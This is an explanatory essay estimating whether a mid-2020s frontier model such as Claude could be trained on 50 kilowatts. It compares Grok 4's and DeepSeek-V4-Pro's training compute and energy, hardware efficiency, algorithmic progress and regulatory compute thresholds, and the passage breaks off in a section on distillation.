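# Could a model like Claude be trained on 50 kilowatts? The efficiency of AI hardware and its physical limits

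## What 50 kilowatts can pay for

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, get their abilities from training, a very long calculation that adjusts billions of stored numbers until the system predicts text and solves problems well. Companies do the largest training runs in purpose-built data centres. The research institute Epoch AI found that the largest single runs drew more than 100 megawatts, which is more than 2,000 times 50 kilowatts (kW).

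Fifty kilowatts is roughly the most that one well-wired American house can draw. Whether that is enough to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, depends on how much arithmetic the training needs and how much arithmetic the hardware can do per unit of energy. Engineers have improved both for years. Physics sets some firm limits on the second, including the Landauer limit, which is the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. The candidate machines range from AI chips now on sale to circuits that nobody has yet built at scale. They also include the human brain, a general intelligence that already learns on very little power.

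### The supply and the bill

Fifty kilowatts is a generous reading of "household power". A house's electrical panel limits how much power it can draw. American homes receive 240 volts, so a 200-amp panel can supply at most 48 kW (240 volts × 200 amps). Gul and Meier (2025), in *Assessing electrification readiness in U.S. single-family homes*, checked photographs of the panels in 348 homes and found that about 60% were rated at 200 amps or more. Another 31% were rated at 100 amps or less, which limits those homes to 24 kW. Large houses were underrepresented in the sample, so the true share of 200-amp panels may be somewhat higher. The US electrical code also requires a safety margin for loads that run continuously, so no electrician would approve a house that drew its maximum power all year.

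The average household uses very little of this capacity. *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (US Energy Information Administration, 2025) gives a mean of 865 kilowatt-hours a month per residential customer for 2024, which is an average of about 1.2 kW. A machine that draws 50 kW continuously uses as much electricity as about 42 average homes.

A company could easily afford the electricity, though the bill would be large for a family. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives an average residential price of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour for August 2026. At that price, a year at 50 kW costs about $79,500. An industrial customer paying the average rate of 9.64 cents would spend about $42,000.

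Practically all of that energy becomes heat, which then has to be removed from the building. Fifty kilowatts is the output of about 33 portable 1.5 kW heaters running day and night. Removing that heat also takes power. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. In every calculation that follows, 50 kW is the total supply for the chips, memory, networking, fans and pumps.

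### Power, energy and arithmetic

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, and one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. Over a year of 8,760 hours, 50 kW supplies 438 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 1.58 × 10^12 joules. Over 100 days it supplies 120 MWh, or 4.3 × 10^11 joules. A year is about as long as a developer could reasonably wait for a training run, and 100 days is closer to current practice. According to Epoch AI, many training runs now exceed 100 days, but they will probably lengthen more slowly from here because the field changes too fast for developers to wait for longer ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 700 times what 50 kW supplies in a year.

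Training a model uses energy to do arithmetic. Computers hold most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a few significant digits and an exponent. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is an amount, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Confusing the two can throw an estimate off by many orders of magnitude. Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier training takes around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one of these operations every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

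The number is so large because of the way training works. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and the model computes a prediction of each next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. It then works out, for each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, which small change would have reduced the error, and makes that change. A prediction costs about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections costs about four more. This gives a standard rule of thumb:

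pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, has 288 billion active parameters (those used in any one prediction) and over 30 trillion tokens of training text, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The rule gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training it.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing at this stage goes into producing the attempts, which researchers call rollouts. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a very large future run would go to rollouts and synthetic data (training text that models write) rather than pretraining.

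A fair count of training FLOP has to include these later stages. *Recital 111* of the European Union's AI Act includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and any other computing meant to improve the model before its release. Research is counted separately here. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on their final training runs. The 50 kilowatts has to power only the final run, with the training recipe already known.

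### Efficiency on paper and in use

FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) measures how much arithmetic a machine does per unit of energy. Because a watt is one joule per second, a machine's FLOP/J equals its FLOP/s per watt, which is how engineers often quote it.

A chip's peak efficiency is the peak rate on its data sheet divided by its power. Real training falls well short of this because arithmetic circuits sit idle while data travels from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak rate that a run achieves is called its utilisation. The equipment around the chips also uses electricity. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the power of the AI chips by 2.03 to allow for other hardware, such as network switches, and by a further 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. These factors imply that about 41% of the electricity reached the AI chips.

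Delivered efficiency, the useful training FLOP divided by all the electricity the site used, accounts for all these losses. Suppose a chip has a peak rate of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts, giving a peak efficiency of 4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. If the training run achieves half the peak rate and the chip uses half of the site's electricity, delivered efficiency is 10^12 FLOP/J, a quarter of the peak efficiency.

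Comparing two machines also requires knowing their precision, the number of bits that store each number. The common formats, FP16, FP8 and FP4, use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible bit patterns from 65,536 to 16. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip designed for FP4 does more operations per joule in that format than in FP16. They also increase rounding error, and if the rounding is too coarse, the model learns badly or stops learning. A manufacturer who quotes FP4 performance next to a rival's FP16 performance is comparing two different kinds of operation.

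### One formula for every machine

With these terms in place, a single calculation applies to any machine on a 50 kW supply:

run time in seconds = FLOP needed / (delivered FLOP/J × 50,000 W)

The part in brackets is the machine's speed in FLOP/s. Fifty kilowatts of the imaginary chip above, which delivers 10^12 FLOP/J, would compute at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2 × 10^9 seconds at that speed, or about 63 years.

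The same formula gives the efficiency needed to meet a deadline. To perform 10^26 FLOP with the 1.58 × 10^12 joules available in a year, the machine would need to deliver about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/J. To finish in 100 days, it would need about 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP/J.

Besides improving hardware, researchers keep finding training methods and data that reach a given level of capability with less computing. This progress, known as algorithmic efficiency, also shortens the run. In the formula, cutting the FLOP needed by a factor of ten shortens the run as much as a tenfold gain in FLOP/J, and the two gains multiply.

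The formula tests only the energy used in the training run, not the energy used to make the chips. A machine could pass and still have too little memory to hold the model or cost too much to build. But if its delivered efficiency is too low, it can't finish the run on 50 kW in the time allowed, regardless of its budget or wiring.

### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether AI training could shrink to household size may have any of three things in mind, and the answers differ enormously.

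One question is whether somebody in a later year could train a model as capable as today's. That level of capability is fixed, so all progress brings it closer. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) has improved by 40% a year, compared with 26% for a broader set of GPUs. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years and grows tenfold in just under seven, not counting any gain from better training methods.

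Training the most capable model of that later year is far harder, because the computing used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's figures. Even with efficiency improving 40% a year, the energy of the largest run roughly triples annually. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, or 80,000 to 320,000 times 50 kW. It treats the trend after 2030 as much less certain, since the cost of a frontier model would by then be reaching hundreds of billions of dollars. While the trend lasts, a household supply can become sufficient to train older frontier models even as it falls further short of what the newest ones require.

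Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes very little energy compared with training it. Ostrovsky estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, 50 kW would be enough for more than 80,000 replies an hour. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use substantially more energy. A chatbot reply takes on the order of 10^14 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP involves as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. A desktop computer that can run a capable model therefore can't necessarily train one.

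Training a model like Claude on 50 kW means reaching a fixed target, the capability of a mid-2020s frontier model, using any machine and method.

### Why regulators have a stake in the answer

Rules and proposed treaties on advanced AI mostly identify frontier training by its size. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements; four of them set thresholds, with outright bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4, 16 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 27 kW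 at full load, so on paper the treaty already covers some clusters that could run on household power. Finding such a site would be harder. The draft's verification methods include satellite and thermal imagery, but a 50 kW site gives off one two-thousandth as much heat as a 100 MW site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses excluding small clusters from monitoring because they cannot carry out large runs, and warns that developers might get around this by linking many of them together. A large enough rise in FLOP/J would also defeat the exclusion, since one small cluster could then carry out a large run by itself. To allow for such changes, Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

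## The training of Grok 4: what a frontier run consumes

The largest publicly estimated training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. AI companies have multiplied their stocks of chips since then, so someone has probably completed a larger run, but no company has published figures that would show it.

### From vague statements to 310 gigawatt-hours

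xAI never gave a full account of the run either. Epoch AI started from the known details of Grok 3, the preceding model, and made an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up the training. This gave 246 million H100-hours, one H100-hour being one of Nvidia's H100 chips working for an hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 102 days to supply that many.

To convert chip-hours into electricity, the institute multiplied them by the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, by the two overhead factors already described, and by three-quarters, because chips in training draw on average about 75% of their peak power:

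246 million hours × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

The overhead factors are open to dispute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind Epoch's database of AI models, uses smaller ones for a typical 2025 cluster. Its factor for the server hardware is 1.82, the ratio of the 10.2 kW an eight-chip Nvidia server draws to the 5.6 kW its chips draw. Its factor for the building is 1.08, based on Google's figures for its own data centres. Using these factors lowers Grok 4's total by roughly a fifth, to about 250 GWh.

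Together, 30,000 average American homes use about 310 GWh of electricity a year. Ostrovsky compares the same run to a town of only 4,000 people. That number is smaller because it is based on all the energy Americans use, including fuel for transport and industry. Epoch AI also estimates that the training used about 750 million litres of water and emitted about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, because xAI's generators burned natural gas.

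Most of the money went on chips. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run from H100 rental rates of around $2 an hour, and again from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both methods gave $490 million. Electricity at those rates cost $25 million to $62 million, at most about an eighth of the total, so xAI had much more reason to save chip time than to save energy.

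### Checking the rate per chip

If 246 million H100-hours produced 5 × 10^26 FLOP, each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the implied utilisation is 57%.

That is higher than it should be. When a developer doesn't report how much computation a run used, Epoch AI often estimates it by multiplying chip-time by the peak rate and an assumed utilisation, and it gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Reinforcement learning should lower the average further, because producing rollouts keeps the arithmetic circuits less busy than pretraining does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips, and less for reinforcement learning.

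xAI may have done part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is about twice as high. Otherwise at least one of the two estimates is off. If the chip-hours are right and utilisation was 40%, the run performed about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the FLOP figure is right, the run needed about 350 million H100-hours and 440 GWh. Either correction is smaller than a factor of 1.5, which matters little beside the vagueness of xAI's statements.

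### The same run on 50 kilowatts

In joules, 310 GWh is about 1.1 × 10^15. The delivered efficiency of the whole site was therefore:

5 × 10^26 FLOP / (1.1 × 10^15 J) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP/J

At that efficiency, 50 kW can run about 39 H100s and their supporting equipment at a training load, providing about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The run would take just over 700 years.

Finishing the run in one year at 50 kilowatts means performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 1.58 × 10^12 joules, which requires a delivered efficiency of about 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP/J. This efficiency, referred to below as the frontier yardstick, is about 700 times what xAI's site achieved. Finishing in 100 days would require about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

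The yardstick depends on an estimate of Grok 4's training FLOP. Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database by confidence. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-supported estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the speculative ones. If the Grok 4 estimate were off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the yardstick would lie between about 1 × 10^14 and 9.5 × 10^14 FLOP/J. Even if the true figure were 31 times lower than the estimate, the machine would have to deliver about 10^13 FLOP/J, more than 20 times what the Grok 4 site delivered.

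### How much computing does Claude take?

Anthropic has said very little about what it takes to train its models. According to a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the company told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leading model in early 2025, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. It also said that later models would be much bigger.

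From remarks like these, Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. Grok 4 provides a rough check on the central estimate because its training cost about one dollar per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $34 million, which fits what Anthropic said.

For two older Claude models, the institute estimated the amount of training computing from scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating scores to training computing, using models whose computing is public. It then found the amount of computing on each curve that matched Claude's score and took the median across the benchmarks. When the institute tried the method on models with known computing, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese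 model DeepSeek-v2, one of the worst cases, was 4.6 times too high.

The figures for the Claude 4 models are even less certain, and Epoch AI labels them speculative. It suggested that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Claude Opus 4, which is larger, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Main basis | Delivered FLOP/J needed to finish in a year on 50 kW | Years on 50 kW at Grok 4's delivered efficiency |
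|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 1.0 × 10^13 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 2.3 × 10^13 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost | 2.2 × 10^13 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | 3.2 × 10^13 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 9.5 × 10^13 | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Chip-hours inferred from Grok 3 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 710 |

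If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic trained a leading model in early 2025 with about a fifteenth of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4. Training a "model like Claude" from those years on 50 kilowatts could require anywhere from about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/J, which is less than a frontier run like Grok 4's would require. Some other developers, including DeepSeek, have also trained capable models with much less computing.

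There seems to be no published estimate of training FLOP for the Claude models of 2026 or for other closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. People on internet forums have guessed at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's largest 2026 models, based on the chips it could have used, but no disclosure from Anthropic supports this figure. If the guess were right, a one-year run on 50 kW would need about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/J.

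Anthropic's total computing sets only a loose upper limit on what it uses to train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 the company was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s (90% interval 0.84 to 1.72 million) across research, training and serving customers. That much computing could supply the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about nine days.

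According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and its own use of Claude. That would pay for about 12 runs like Grok 4's, so Anthropic could have afforded a much larger one. Outsiders can't repeat the chip-hour calculation for Claude, though, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the money between training and research, or how it divides its work among the four makes of chip it uses.

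### The computing behind the final run

The 310 GWh powered one successful run. Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models behind such runs. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs of these companies' released models would have cost and divided that by total spending on research computing.

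Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of about $5 billion in research and development spending at OpenAI, 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%.

These shares of spending would differ from the shares of arithmetic, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix failed jobs or wait between runs. A dollar of research therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training. In a joint forecast, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describe AI's power use as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. That is hard to reconcile with final runs accounting for a tenth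 of OpenAI's research spending, unless "training" in the forecast includes many runs besides the final ones.

If Grok 4 had the same ratio of total spending to final-run spending as OpenAI's models, and energy use followed spending, its whole development programme would have taken about ten times as much electricity as the final run, or some 7,000 years at 50 kW. A household developer who already had the recipe could skip most of that. Denain and Wu say that a competitor who learns from the frontier what works could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their data only partly support this. MiniMax spent a larger share of its money on final runs than OpenAI did, as expected of a company following others, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

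Generating synthetic data is harder to classify. The EU's AI Act counts it as training, while Denain and Wu group it with research. A household run could start from a finished data set, but another machine would already have used energy to produce it.

### A target that keeps growing

Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If that rate continues from Grok 4, the largest model of mid-2026 would take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, and that of mid-2027 about 1.25 × 10^28. To train them in a year on 50 kW, a machine would have to deliver about 1.6 × 10^15 and 8 × 10^15 FLOP/J, respectively. The energy efficiency of chips improves by only 40% a year, so the shortfall would grow from a factor of 700 for Grok 4 to about 2,500 in mid-2026 and 9,000 in mid-2027.

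Training runs above 10^26 FLOP are also becoming common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first that Epoch AI recorded. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Without training figures for 2026, nobody outside the companies can confirm that the fivefold trend has held. Spending on computing has kept rising. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that money pays for serving customers and for research, so it is weak evidence about the size of any single run.

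Power grows more slowly than computing because chips do more arithmetic per joule each year and runs have been getting longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018. To forecast power, Epoch AI and EPRI divide the growth in computing by the growth in energy efficiency and in run length. If computing grows 4.5-fold a year, energy efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, a year.

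The forecast has the power drawn by the largest training run growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, compared with 2.2 in the past, which gives 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. Extrapolating from Grok 4 gives a similar range. If its run lasted about 100 days, it drew around 125 megawatts on average, and four and a half years of growth at those rates would bring that to 4 to 15 gigawatts.

The assumption that training runs will get longer is one of the forecast's weaker ones. If developers refuse to wait longer for their models, they will have to either add chips faster, which requires more power, or accept slower growth in computing. The forecast also leaves open whether anyone can supply so much electricity to a single run. Ostrovsky notes that the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. A run near the top of the range would therefore probably have to be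 spread over several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

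## The training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro: how far the need for computing can fall

Outsiders know far more about DeepSeek-V4-Pro than about Grok 4. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preview of the model in spring 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the finished parameters. It was then the largest open-weight model available, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of active parameters and training tokens. The pretraining computing calculated from these figures is about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

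### Three per cent of the parameters at a time

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes the token by itself. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feedforward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

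V4-Pro has 61 layers. Each contains one shared expert that processes every token and 384 others, from which a router picks six per token. An expert consists of three grids of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. Together, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model, but each token passes through only 28 billion of them. Another 21 billion parameters outside the experts are active for each token, most of them in attention.

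Experts that the router doesn't choose do no arithmetic for that token, so the computing needed for training depends on the active parameters. If every token used all 1.6 trillion parameters, pretraining would take 33 times as much computing, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4. The model would probably be somewhat better, but the loss from using so few parameters seems small. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from 2023, matched a conventional model with more than five times as many active parameters. DeepSeek has since reduced the share of parameters used for each token, to about one in 18 in V3 and one in 33 in V4-Pro.

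The design saves no memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so the machine has to store all of them.

### From tokens to FLOP

DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 49 × 10^9 parameters × 33 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a slight underestimate, because the rule includes only multiplications by parameters. Attention also compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. DeepSeek reduced this computation by merging the stored data for every 4 or 128 tokens into a single entry. If the company used this compression from the start, attention would have added about 6% for the 4,000-token passages used at the start of training. Later passages were up to a million tokens long and required more computation per token.

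The rule also leaves out everything after pretraining. DeepSeek made separate copies of the model for mathematics, coding and other fields, trained each with reinforcement learning, and then combined their skills in one model. It hasn't said how much computing this took. *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned online summary, puts the computing used for post-training the previous model, V3.2, at more than 10% of that used for pretraining. A total of 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP seems plausible for V4-Pro. Pretraining alone is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the complete run almost certainly exceeds it.

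There seems to be no published figure for V4-Pro's chip-hours either, but there is one for V3. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 2.788 million H800-hours for training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of its 16-bit peak. At the same rate, pretraining V4-Pro would take about 8.2 million H800-hours and cost around $16 million at $2 an hour, compared with $490 million for Grok 4.

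### Fourteen years on 50 kilowatts

At the delivered efficiency of Grok 4's site, pretraining V4-Pro would use about 2.2 × 10^13 joules, or 6 GWh, which a 50 kW supply would take about 14 years to provide. Scaling up from V3's chip-hours, with the overhead factors Epoch AI used for Grok 4, gives 10.5 GWh and 24 years. This second estimate is higher because each chip did less computation per second in DeepSeek's training. The rate per chip estimated for Grok 4 already looked high, so 14 years may be optimistic for hardware of that generation. DeepSeek may also have used other chips for V4-Pro, since it tested some of its software on Huawei processors as well as Nvidia's.

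To finish in one year, a machine would have to deliver:

9.7 × 10^24 FLOP / (1.58 × 10^12 J) ≈ 6 × 10^12 FLOP/J

This figure is the near-frontier yardstick, about a fiftieth of the frontier yardstick and 14 times the efficiency that Grok 4's site achieved. Finishing in 100 days instead of a year would require about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP/J. If attention and post-training add 30% to the computing, the one-year figure rises to 8 × 10^12 FLOP/J. That increase is small compared with the differences between the machines in the following sections.

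DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 32 trillion tokens. Its pretraining required about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about three and a half years on 50 kW at Grok 4's efficiency.

### How close V4-Pro came to the frontier

V4-Pro is a useful near-frontier yardstick only if it was near the frontier, and DeepSeek thought it was. On reasoning tests, the company found V4-Pro slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the best closed models, and put the lag at about 3 to 6 months. V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. On 30 programming tasks from DeepSeek's engineers, V4-Pro passed 67%, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47%) and just below Claude Opus 4.5 (70%).

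The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), however, put V4-Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. V4-Pro did well on public mathematics and science tests and worse on tests that developers can't see in advance. In one of these, PortBench, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task.

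I give more weight to CAISI's estimate, because CAISI committed to its tests before it had results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. Even by that estimate, V4-Pro was about as capable as the best models of August 2025, which came out a month after Grok 4, so it is a fair stand-in for a mid-2020s frontier model.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

If V4-Pro matched models of Grok 4's generation with so much less computing, the next question is how much further the requirement can fall. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of capability and comparing how much computing is needed to train a model to that level in successive years.

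One way to estimate the rate is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less computing than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify at any one score, so the slope can be far off. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of the evidence, mentions one result of 30,000-fold a year.

How fast the need for computing appears to fall depends greatly on which earlier model V4-Pro is compared with. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rated GPT-5 slightly above Grok 4, so if CAISI is right, V4-Pro at least roughly matched Grok 4. It did so nine months later with a fiftieth of the computing, a fall of nearly 200-fold a year. Comparing V4-Pro with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, gives a fall of only about 3-fold a year. Neither comparison is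 a good basis for a forecast. The rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too low because V4-Pro is the better model, and the Grok comparison sets V4-Pro's pretraining alone against Grok 4's entire training run.

The other approach fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computing F as follows:

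C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

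The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. The first two Llama families give rates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, which the researchers couldn't explain. To allow for this, they give a range of 1- to 50-fold a year, where 1-fold means no progress.

### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

Ho and other researchers (2024) found that the pretraining computing needed for a given capability fell about 3-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes that paper as the standard work but estimates much faster falls for 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend line for each of several capability levels. The median slope is a 16-fold fall a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of each level is about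 60-fold.

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. The 2024 paper left out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement. The institute's post included it and also measured catch-up progress, which is how little computing later developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Catching up should be easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers can copy methods that work and learn from the leader's outputs. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for a household run, since the target is fixed.

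The 60-fold figure still looks too high. Some of the lines start from models such as Grok, which used enormous amounts of computing, and that makes the later savings look larger. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author replied that capability levels without those models still gave rates of 16- to 26-fold a year. The author forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress.

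Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism of the 2024 paper, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

For a household developer, the differences between these rates amount to a few years' wait. On hardware as efficient as Grok 4's site, V4-Pro needs a 14-fold fall in computing to fit the one-year budget, and Grok 4 needs a 700-fold fall. If each rate held steady, the waits would be:

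| Fall in computing needed per year | Basis | Years for a 14-fold fall | Years for a 700-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 paper, pretraining only | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 16-fold | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | Same post, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.6 |

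These waits seem suspiciously short. If methods became 10 times more efficient every year, they would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In its review, Epoch AI finds that hard to believe because the two designs are so similar, and suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

DeepSeek's models also suggest slower progress in pretraining. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, though it did worse on some coding and mathematics tests. V3.2 builds on V3, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash came out well over a year after V3, and its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less. A faster rate could still be right if most recent progress came from post-training, or if V4-Flash is better than those scores show.

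### Learning from another model's answers

Some of the measured savings rely on computing already used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which token came next in a text. A teacher can also supply a probability for every token that might have come next, so the student learns more from each example.

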